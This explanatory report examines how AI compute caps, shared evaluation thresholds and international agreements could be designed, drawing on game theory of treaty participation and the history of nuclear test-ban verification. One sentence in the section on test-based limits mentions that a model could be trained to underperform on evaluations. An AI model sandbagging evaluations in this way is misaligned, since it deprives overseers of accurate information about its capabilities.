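# Limits on AI compute and shared evaluation thresholds: when two parties are enough and when nearly everyone must join

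## What AI developers might limit together, and why the number of parties matters

Companies and governments that worry about the speed of artificial intelligence (AI) development can agree to limit it. They might cap the computing power that goes into AI systems. They might also promise to add safeguards, or to hold back a release, once a system reaches a certain result on a test. Who must join depends on what the agreement is meant to achieve. Two companies that want to stop rushing each other may need little more than an agreement between themselves. Governments that want to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system must either get everyone with the means to build it to join, or keep those means from anyone who doesn't.

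In July 2026, staff of competing AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, objects that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. The vagueness matters because the number of parties an agreement needs depends on what they limit.

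### From FLOP to chips

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI models (setting their internal numbers from data) or to run the finished models for users (inference). Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a figure of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about thirty times larger.

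Inspectors cannot count FLOP by looking at a building, but they can count chips, so a limit in FLOP needs a conversion. The usual yardstick is the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs fall well short of the peak because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Suppose each H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak, and the run lasts 100 days:

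- 100 days = 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds
- 10²⁶ FLOP ÷ 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.16 × 10¹⁹ operations a second
- 1.16 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 29,000 chips

The 40% is a fair assumption for large runs on this chip. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 on H100 clusters, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) uses the same range for its own estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets a training target of more than 40%, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also uses 40%. Smaller runs can reach higher rates: *Deep Ignorance* (2025) records 56% of peak, which would lower the count to about 21,000 chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for the H800, a variant with slower memory and links. At those rates, the same run would take between 33,000 and 78,000 chips.

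Treaty drafters should worry most about the low estimates of how many chips a violator would need, since a determined violator will use its chips efficiently and may be patient. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense. A violator willing to train for nine months would need only about 11,000 H100s.

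Fleets mix many kinds of chip, and analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, though not all by the same method. Scher and colleagues compare chips by their 16-bit speed, while Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) compares them by 8-bit speed where a chip supports it. Both use peak speed and ignore how much work the chips actually do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips that averaged 18% of a peak of 2,250 trillion operations a second per chip. A B300 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents by peak 16-bit speed, but in that run each one did roughly as much useful work as one H100 running at 40% of its peak.

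### Where a compute cap can sit

Negotiators can cap a single training run, a pool of chips, or the share of a developer's compute that goes into making models more capable.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Some other proposals would allow far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four with a strict limit, of which one sets it at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Developers could get around a cap on each run by training an existing model further, by distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs), or by spreading a run across several sites (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Scher and colleagues therefore add a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the treaty. By their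 count, 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and many were free for anyone to download.

A pool cap limits how many chips may be grouped or work together. Scher and colleagues allow pools of no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They count chips as one pool if the chips share a site, are connected by fast links, or work jointly on a task, so an owner could not evade the cap by splitting a cluster on paper. The pool cap backs up the cap on training runs, because 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Two of the other proposals set pool limits of 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at peak speed.

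Neither of these covers most of what a developer does with its research chips. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only about 10% of that. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Such experiments can be large because, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), many ideas that work at small scale fail at a larger one. The extent to which compute limits research as a whole is not publicly known.

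A research-share cap would limit the fraction of a company's compute that goes to this work. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have each company use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving about 5% for capability research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an AI pause, assumes that a developer at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and that progress rises with the square root of that compute. On those assumptions, a cut from 50% to 5% slows research only to about a third of its former pace. The model also assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so after about 20 months the 5% would be as much compute as the 50% was at the start. To keep its effect, a share cap would have to tighten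 over time or be combined with a cap on total compute.

It also requires someone to decide which work belongs in which category. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) states that enforcement requires a workable distinction between inference, safety research and capability research. AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could separate safety work from capability work, which is why the publication rule is included. Under that rule, a company that did capability research on its safety chips would pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors.

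### Limits that depend on a test

An evaluation threshold consists of a test, a trigger level, and the response that the parties owe once a model reaches that level. For example, two developers might have their models try to break into the same set of simulated computer networks, set the trigger at success on half of them, and agree to withhold any model that reaches it until outside experts have approved its safeguards. If they shared only the test, each could decide for itself that no score required a response.

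Existing proposals tend to define some parts precisely and others loosely. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, an international technical body watches the larger permitted training runs and can order a pause if it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft specifies the response but sets no fixed trigger. AI Futures Project suggests a precise trigger, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, but the risk is estimated by averaging several assessors' judgments.

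Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but they settle for limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A compute cap can stop a training run before it begins, while most evaluation thresholds apply to a model that already exists and that someone could steal or misuse. A company could also train a model to underperform on evaluations, though AI Futures Project expects that auditors with enough access could usually detect this.

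### Two parties, a few, or nearly everyone

A bilateral agreement has two parties, which may be companies or states. A club has a few members and leaves others outside. Near-universal participation means almost every actor able to defeat the agreement's purpose has joined. There can be only a few such actors, or very many if the means to defeat it are cheap.

The kind of party that signs matters as much as the number of parties. A company can commit only itself, while a state can make law for every company on its territory. In the draft treaty, each state promises to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from training above the limit. Epoch AI believes that the five developers with the most compute in 2025–2026 were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, all based in the United States. A deal between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind the other three, but a deal between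 the United States and China could cover all five, along with every Chinese developer.

An agreement could also cover the owners of the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If only the two developers agreed to use fewer chips, the cloud companies would be free to rent the spare ones to somebody else.

The number of states needed depends on what they want to achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if China stopped as well, the next actor would probably catch up within a couple of years. These are rough guesses based on the gaps between developers in 2025. If they are right, a bilateral agreement is a reasonable way to gain a year or two for safety work, but a poor way to secure the halt, possibly lasting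 decades, that Scher and colleagues want. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an intermediate case, in which the NATO countries and China have signed but states with much less capability have not. A voluntary agreement also becomes harder to hold together as more states join.

### How a limit comes undone

A free rider benefits from others' restraint without restraining itself. If American companies had to spend a quarter of their compute on published safety research, a developer abroad could read the results and use all its own chips for capability research.

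Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places or actors that the agreement does not cover. It can happen within a single country. AI Futures Project points out that a company with a cap on its research share of compute could sell inference to an outside firm, have that firm use it to generate training data, and take the data back. The compute would be recorded as customer use.

Verification means checking whether parties keep their commitments, for example by having American and Chinese inspectors read the code for a large training run before it starts. Enforcement means penalizing those that don't, for example by ending chip exports to them. Verification can succeed without enforcement, because a party may know of a breach but have no response it is willing to use.

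Governments worry most about breakout, a secret or open violation meant to gain a lead before others can respond. A state might join a pause, keep a hidden data centre running, and reveal a far stronger model a year later. The response window is the time in which the others can still respond. In Gan's model, it shrinks during a pause because chips keep accumulating while the rules keep everyone's models from advancing.

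### Four questions for any agreement

These terms reduce to four questions that can be asked about a nuclear treaty or a banking rule as well as a limit on AI.

1. *Who can defeat the limit?* For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP it is anyone who can bring together about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or fewer for longer. That is a wider group than the leading developers, since Epoch AI finds that a lot of AI compute lies outside them. It is also growing: Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the compute needed for a dangerous capability may fall, which would let still more actors break an unchanged rule.

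2. *What do outsiders gain?* They may win customers or a military lead. They may also lose something, if they had been living off the members' progress. AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy or steal. The evidence on how much followers copy is thin. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company which learns from the leaders needs fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of its research spending. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese developers, against 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax fits the idea and Z.ai hardly does, and three companies cannot settle it.

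3. *How would the others see a breach?* For a pool cap they have to find and count chips, and a site with 29,000 H100s is large enough to show up in satellite images. For a cap on training runs they must also know what the chips were doing for months. A research-share cap calls for people inside the company, and AI Futures Project would ideally give auditors the access of a privileged employee. Current practice is far from this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no independent technical check on reported training compute in the regimes it reviews, and notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement with their developers.

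4. *What follows a breach?* Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave the response open. Scher and colleagues begin with diplomacy and sanctions and would go as far as disrupting the offending project. Finke assumes that members have little material hold over one another and comply mainly for the sake of their reputation. His answer to a threat from outside is a right to withdraw. If a non-member acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build the facilities, members could leave at four months' notice, about the time that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. One outsider with enough chips would then give every member a reason to go.

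## How many parties a voluntary agreement can hold

Finke's treaty would include a right to withdraw, but states can usually leave a treaty anyway by giving enough notice, and no rule obliges them to join one. The economist Scott Barrett (1999) points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party can effectively enforce an agreement between countries. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in and keeping its promises than by leaving or cheating. Companies can instead sign a contract and let a court enforce it, if the law allows them to cooperate.

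Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many countries a self-enforcing agreement can hold. The number is often very small, and it tends to be smallest where cooperation would do the most good. Barrett had pollution in mind, but the model applies to any restraint that benefits everyone, including those who don't take part.

### Why only three out of ten stay in

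Each actor in the model either restrains itself or doesn't. In the simplest version, an actor that restrains itself loses *c* and gives every actor, itself included, a benefit *d*. If *z* actors restrain themselves, each of them gets *dz* − *c*, and everyone else gets *dz*.

Suppose there are ten equal actors, and each one that restrains itself loses 2.5 but gives every actor, itself included, a benefit of 1. An actor that restrained itself alone would lose 1.5 overall, so none would do it. If all ten restrained themselves, each would gain 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. But an actor that dropped out while the other nine continued would gain 9.

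Barrett then lets the actors form an agreement. Each decides whether to join, the members decide together what is best for them as a group, and the outsiders decide separately. Outsiders never restrain themselves, and members do so only if there are enough of them for each to gain more than it loses. Two members would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 by restraining themselves, so they wouldn't do it, while three would each get 0.5.

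An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Three members pass both parts of this test:

- If one leaves, the other two no longer cover their costs and stop. The one that left then earns 0 instead of 0.5.
- If a fourth joins, it earns 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Outside, it was earning 3.

An agreement with four members doesn't hold, because a member can raise its earnings from 1.5 to 3 by leaving, knowing that the other three will still find it worthwhile to go on. Every larger group fails for the same reason. That leaves three members earning 0.5 each and seven outsiders earning 3 each, a total of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

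The stable number of members in this version is the smallest whole number above *c*/*d*. It doesn't depend on how many actors there are, so there would still be three members with 200 countries instead of ten. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the same theory to infectious disease, describes the mechanism as a carrot and a stick, in which members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, even though doing less hurts them too. In the example, the stick works only at three members, because that is the only size at which one departure makes the others stop.

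Agreements can be much larger when the benefits of restraint barely exceed its cost. In one of Barrett's examples, there are 150 countries, and each country's restraint costs it 149 and gives every country, including itself, 1. All 150 can stay in the agreement because if one left, the rest would gain nothing by continuing. But each country is only 1 better off than with no agreement. If restraint cost 2.5 instead, full participation would be worth 147.5 to each country, but an agreement could hold only three countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already found in two models that treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

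A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has solved the problem. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* summarizes the prediction that agreements will be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. Barrett describes how countries can also free-ride together, by all signing a treaty that requires too little of them because they could not have enforced anything stronger.

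### When two large actors are enough

Real actors are unequal, and a few of them often cause most of a danger. Suppose each large actor would gain 10 if the danger were removed completely and loses 5 by restraining itself. Suppose also that the danger falls in proportion to the share that the restrained actors were causing. If two large actors together cause a share *s* of the danger and both restrain themselves, each has a net gain of 10*s* − 5, which is positive only if *s* is more than half.

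Suppose one actor causes 35% of the danger and another causes 30%. Together they can remove 65% of it, which is worth 6.5 to each. Each gives up 5 to do so, for a net gain of 1.5. Neither would act alone, since even the larger one would get only 3.5 for the 5 it gave up. If either leaves, the other stops as well and both lose their 1.5, so the pair is stable. A third actor that causes 15% of the danger would also have to give up 5, but would get only 1.5 from its own restraint. It stays out, and the pair doesn't need it. Two actors that cause 25% and 20% of the danger would each lose 0.5 by signing, so they have no reason to sign.

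The test is crude for AI because it takes outsiders' behaviour as fixed, when they may expand to fill the gap. If they replaced a quarter of what the pair gave up, the pair would have to account for two-thirds of the danger, up from half, for restraint to be worthwhile. The test also leaves out the customers or military lead that members may lose to outsiders. If each member valued that loss at 2, its total loss from restraint would be 7, and the pair would have to account for more than 70% of the danger. Such losses may also grow as outsiders catch up, so a pair that gains in the first year of a pause could be worse off by the third.

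The one-half threshold also depends on restraint being all or nothing. In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) lets each country choose the level of its carbon price, a charge on each ton of carbon dioxide. A country acting alone counts only the damage to itself, so it sets a low price. With countries of realistic size, the average price is about 12% of what would be best for the world. Any two countries can do better if each counts the damage to both. This works even if they cause less than half of all emissions, because they can match their effort to the benefit the pair receives.

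A voluntary agreement can hold only two countries, or at most three. As more countries join, the agreed carbon price moves further from what each would choose alone, and leaving becomes more tempting. Ten identical countries would form five pairs. Their average price would be twice what they would set separately, but only a fifth of what would be best for all ten together. Countries of different sizes would pair off with their nearest equals, the largest with the second largest. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example.

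### When one outsider ruins everything

In both examples so far, each actor's restraint helps a little regardless of what the others do. But if any one of ten actors could release something catastrophic, restraint by the other nine may achieve nothing.

Suppose success adds 4 to each player's payoff, restraint subtracts 2.5, and success requires every player to hold back. A player who expects all the others to hold back gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by doing the same and 0 by refusing. It has no reason to free-ride, because its own refusal would prevent success. A player who expects even one refusal would lose 2.5 by holding back and gain nothing, so it refuses too. Universal restraint and universal refusal are therefore both equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing its choice alone. Everyone prefers universal restraint, but a player who doubts that the others will hold back may still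 refuse.

The more players an agreement has, the more reliable each must be for restraint to be worthwhile. With two players, restraint is worthwhile if 4*p* is more than 2.5, where *p* is the chance that the other holds back, so each needs more than 62.5% confidence in the other. With ten players, the chance that all nine others hold back has to exceed 62.5%. If they decide independently, each has to be about 95% reliable, because 0.95 to the ninth power is about 0.63. At 90% each, the chance that all nine hold back is only 39%, and restraint loses 0.95 on average. With 200 players, each has to be nearly 99.8% reliable.

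Independence is a strong assumption. If the nine would either all keep the agreement or all break it, for instance because they follow the same great power, 62.5% confidence in the group is enough. Inspections can also raise confidence, and they help more here than in Barrett's basic example, where actors refuse even when they know what everyone else will do.

A player with different interests is a more serious problem. If one of the ten values success at only 1, or would gain a decisive lead by breaking the limit, it refuses even if it trusts everyone completely. The agreement is then worthless to the rest. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on governance, analyses a version in which players choose how much effort to make and the lowest effort decides the result for all. Any common level of effort is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level the most reluctant player would choose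 on its own.

The others could pay a reluctant player to join. A player who values success at 1 and pays 2.5 is short by 1.5, and the nine others gain 1.5 each, so about 0.17 from each of them would cover it. But then every player has a reason to pretend to be reluctant. Nordhaus gives another reason for caution, using an example in which three regions divide a gain of 300 by majority vote. If they split it equally, two of them could agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. For any division, some majority would do better under a different one, so no division is stable.

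Many dangers fall between these cases, because the world could tolerate only a few violators. Nordhaus considers a climate catastrophe that happens once total emissions pass some level. Many groups of countries could keep emissions below that level. He suspects that such an arrangement could survive one country changing its mind but not several at once.

### Trade penalties and the tipping point

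Members in the first example could punish a departure only by giving up their own restraint, which hurt them as well. A penalty taken from some other part of their relations changes the incentives. Suppose that the members refuse to trade with outsiders, and that each broken trading link costs an outsider 0.3. An actor deciding whether to join, when *m* others are already in, then compares two amounts:

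- outside, it earns *m* − 0.3*m*
- inside, it earns (*m* + 1) − 2.5

The two are equal when 0.3*m* = 1.5, so joining breaks even once five others are in. If a new member also loses 0.3 for each broken link, it loses 0.3 for each of the 9 − *m* actors still outside. Joining then breaks even once seven others are in.

| Others already in | Stay out | Join, if only outsiders pay | Join, if both sides pay |
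|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | −4.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The tipping points are five and seven participants. Below them, an actor does better by staying out. Above them, each new participant makes staying out worse for the rest, until all ten have joined. There are then no outsiders to punish, so the penalties burden no one. A penalty can make full participation stable, but it doesn't bring the actors to that point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a shared benefit produces at best a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do and stay out if they don't.

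A small club may never grow into a large one. If the ban hurts only outsiders, the three-member club from the first example can impose it and remain stable, but a fourth actor would get 1.5 by joining and 2.1 by staying out. If the ban hurts both sides, the three members would each lose 2.1 in trade with the seven outsiders. That is more than the 0.5 they gain from the agreement, so nobody would believe they meant to impose the ban.

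Treaty drafters can deal with this through a minimum participation clause, under which obligations begin only once enough parties have joined. Suppose only outsiders incur a loss and the treaty takes effect at six members. If fewer than five others sign, a signer loses nothing because the treaty isn't in force. If exactly five others sign, the sixth signature brings it into force and earns the signer 3.5 instead of 0. If more than five others sign, joining is better than staying out. Signing is never the worse choice, so an actor doesn't have to guess what the others will do. If both sides incur a loss, a threshold of eight has the same effect. *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements* (Barrett, 1997) describes how a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause can sustain full cooperation without any country restricting trade.

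The clause is much less effective without a penalty. Ten actors could agree that nobody has to do anything until all ten have joined. But if one refused, the other nine could earn 6.5 each by going ahead anyway, so they would have good reason to drop the clause. A threshold of three is believable in the first example because two members really would stop. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and takes this as a sign that the clauses mostly help countries coordinate and do little to deter free riders. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, argue that the clauses can do more. In their model, countries choose the threshold themselves, and even those that would like to free-ride accept a binding one, which then sustains a partial but worthwhile coalition.

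Whether members would carry out the threat depends on whether the ban benefits them. Barrett argues that the bans in the ozone treaty were credible mainly because of leakage, the movement of production to non-members. Where leakage would otherwise have occurred, a ban protected the members' own efforts. Without that benefit, a ban only harms members, and they will be tempted to keep trading. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that strong trade restrictions may lack both credibility and legitimacy, and prefers separate climate agreements on individual gases.

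### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus tested a penalty of this kind in a model of the world economy with 15 regions, including the United States, China, the European Union and India. Members of his proposed climate club keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff does not depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

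The United States is an example of how a tariff changes the incentives. Suppose all the other rich countries have joined a club with a price of $25 a ton. With no tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from the tariffs it would collect as a member from the countries still outside. In the terms of the ten-actor example, the tariff costs only outsiders money, and members profit from it.

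Nordhaus modeled 44 versions of the club, with carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from 0% to 10%. He counted a club as stable only if no group of regions could gain by changing sides together, which is a stricter test than Barrett's.

With no tariff, no region joined at any price. The result was the same when he started with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which had no penalty for staying out. In every run, countries left until each was acting alone.

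With a target carbon price of $12.50 or $25, tariffs of 2–3% were enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gain. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions out, and at medium tariffs the world's average carbon price was lower than with a target of $50. A higher target makes cutting emissions much more expensive but doesn't raise the cost of the tariff, so at $100 most countries would rather pay the tariff. It also costs them little, because so few members charge it.

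The same holds in the ten-actor example. If the obligation is half as large, so that each restrained actor gives up 1.25 and gives everyone 0.5, the tipping point falls from five other members to three. If the obligation doubles, joining would break even only with ten other members, but there are only nine other actors. A fixed penalty can support only a limited amount of restraint, so members who want a stricter limit also need a harsher penalty.

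Nordhaus presents this as an extended example and does not propose an actual treaty. He assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and would have countries amend trade law to forbid retaliation. A trade war would bring the model closer to the version in which both sides pay. He also warns that such a club could damage the open trading system. But the historical record supports his general point about penalties. Drawing on Barrett's review of environmental treaties, he finds that very few treaties on global problems made countries do much more than they would have done anyway, and that those few had penalties from outside the problem itself.

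### Identical players, single choices and assumed compliance

Barrett's basic model treats every country as identical, so it can't be used to predict which ones will join, or whether the three members will be the three that matter. In Nordhaus's model, which drops this assumption, Canada joined in 88% of the versions with a tariff, the United States in 70%, China in 63% and South Africa in 45%. Countries that use a lot of carbon and have high costs of cutting it tended to stay out. Differences between countries can also change the effect of a penalty. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) models two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and in how much damage they suffer. Depending on these differences, the threat of an embargo can hold together a global agreement that would otherwise fail, or it can be unnecessary,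 ineffective or even counterproductive.

The model also has each country choose only once, whereas real governments deal with one another for decades. Repeated dealings ought to help, since other countries can later punish one that cheats. The standard results on repeated games, known as folk theorems, show that any number of patient players can sustain full cooperation. For example, all ten countries could promise to abandon restraint for good if any of them ever cheats.

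Barrett replies that nobody would carry out such a threat, because the players can meet and renegotiate. He looks instead for a punishment that the others would still want to impose when the time came. Suppose that one of the ten cheats for a round, then makes amends by restraining itself alone for a round. Each of the other nine earns 1 in that round, but would earn 7.5 if they forgave the cheat and all ten returned to restraint. They therefore forgive it, and the next potential cheat knows that they will. With three members, the two punishers each earn 1 by punishing and 0.5 by forgiving, so they punish. The answer is three members in the repeated game, as it is in the single choice.

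Barrett also shows that letting only some members carry out the punishment doesn't help, since those who kept up their restraint would lose from the punishment and want to forgive. But this concerns full cooperation, and he says little about partial cooperation, where repeated dealings may achieve more. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* reports higher cooperation with several overlapping coalitions than with a single one. Barrett's argument also depends on how easily members can forgive. A penalty written into domestic law might be harder to bargain away than a diplomatic threat, because a legislature would have to vote to lift it.

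Finally, the basic model assumes that members keep their promises. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think states mostly do, out of respect for international law and with little need for sanctions. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom reply that states comply because most treaties ask for little that they wouldn't have done anyway. Barrett accepts the Chayeses' view for the sake of argument, and his model still yields three members, because a norm of keeping treaties doesn't oblige anyone to sign one. He adds that a treaty that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, since the worst a cheating member can do is act as if it had left.

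That last step holds only if the others can see the cheating, and Barrett assumes that all actions are public. A secret violator does better than an open outsider because it keeps the privileges of a member. When all ten actors have joined the agreement with trade penalties, an honest member earns 7.5, an open outsider earns 6.3, and a member that secretly abandons restraint earns 9 and avoids the penalty. If discovery brought the same trade ban, which lowers earnings by 2.7, a member would do better by staying honest only if the chance of getting caught was above about 56%.

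## Nuclear limits: two-party caps and the universal test ban

For as long as governments have tried to limit nuclear weapons, they have argued about whether they would detect cheating. They have also tried treaties with very different numbers of members.

| Treaty | Signed | What it limits | Whose consent it needed | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | US, Soviet Union, Britain | In force |
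| Threshold Test Ban | 1974 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | US, Soviet Union | In force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | US, Soviet Union | Ended 2019 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 44 named states | Not in force |
| New START | 2010 | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | US, Russia | Expired February 2026 |

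### Three powers stop testing in the air

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain first tried to ban every nuclear test, but they couldn't agree on inspections. By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviet government offered three. The three powers settled for banning the tests they could detect from outside the testing country. The 1963 treaty prohibited explosive testing everywhere except underground, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A test in the air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect and analyse, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

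France and China refused to join the 1963 treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. They carried out about sixty atmospheric tests after 1963, compared with more than 400 by the three signatories before then. Their tests added to the world's fallout, but every test a signatory gave up still made the air cleaner than it would have been. The signatories also didn't need to resume atmospheric testing to keep up, because they could develop the same weapons underground. France moved its own tests underground after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice.

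The agreement held partly because it did not restrict the arms race. In *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007), a participant in later talks recalls that the three powers, France and China all kept testing intensively underground, and that India and Pakistan later did the same.

### A limit of 150 kilotons

President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It bans underground tests with a yield (the energy released) of more than 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow, but overnight his defense secretary insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of the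 three limits, so the choice probably had more to do with protecting the US weapons program than with verification. The limit took effect only in 1976. Until then, the United States tested new warheads at about two to seven times the limit and assumed the Soviet Union was doing the same.

A companion treaty in 1976 applied the limit to individual explosions for civil engineering, so that neither side could pass off a weapons test as a construction project. Both treaties excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, because designers can't predict a yield exactly.

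Stations around the world can easily detect an explosion of 150 kilotons, but measuring it is harder. Analysts do it in two steps:

- magnitude = log(*A* ÷ *T*) + a correction for distance
- magnitude = *a* + *b* × log(yield) + a correction for the test site

*A* is the height of the largest of the first waves to arrive, and *T* is the length of one wave cycle. Analysts average the magnitude over many stations and solve the second equation for the yield. The Americans derived *a* and *b* from tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the signal. The rock under the Soviet sites absorbs less, so a bomb in Kazakhstan sends out stronger waves than the same bomb in Nevada. Without the site correction, an analyst will overestimate the Soviet yield. US scientists had known about the problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons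 for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

### How a legal test can look like a violation

Even with the right site correction, some random error remains. The US government said its method was accurate to within a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Half of all tests at exactly the 150-kiloton legal limit would therefore appear to be violations, and about a fifth would measure above 200 kilotons. Over ten such tests, there would be about a 90% chance of at least one measurement above 200 kilotons.

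An error in the site correction shifts every estimate in the same direction. In 1977, an Air Force review panel agreed that estimates for Soviet tests needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid missing a violation. Suppose the full correction would have halved each estimate. Because the correction applies to magnitude, which is logarithmic, half of it would divide each estimate by only the square root of two. A legal 150-kiloton test would then be estimated at 212 kilotons on average, and about five out of six such tests would appear to break the treaty.

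From 1981 until 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) supported the accusations. Most of the suspicious tests took place at one site in Kazakhstan, and the foundation regarded the 1977 correction as a way for the Carter administration to avoid a confrontation. Evernden and Marsh replied in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) that the accusers had not properly allowed for the geology. Van der Vink and Paine report that a few Soviet tests still measured above 150 kilotons with the best available correction, but that all of these were within the scatter expected from legal tests.

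Officials also confused the uncertainty of a measurement with an opportunity to cheat. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300. But a government planning a 300-kiloton test would have only one chance in 40 that it would be measured at 150 or less, and the same chance that it would be measured at more than 600. The Nixon and Ford administrations had considered the same factor-of-two uncertainty good enough. They reasoned that a series of oversized tests would be detected, and that a single undetected violation would be worth little.

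The Reagan administration rejected seismic measurement and asked for a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up at a speed that indicates the yield. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable can change the estimate by 50 kilotons.

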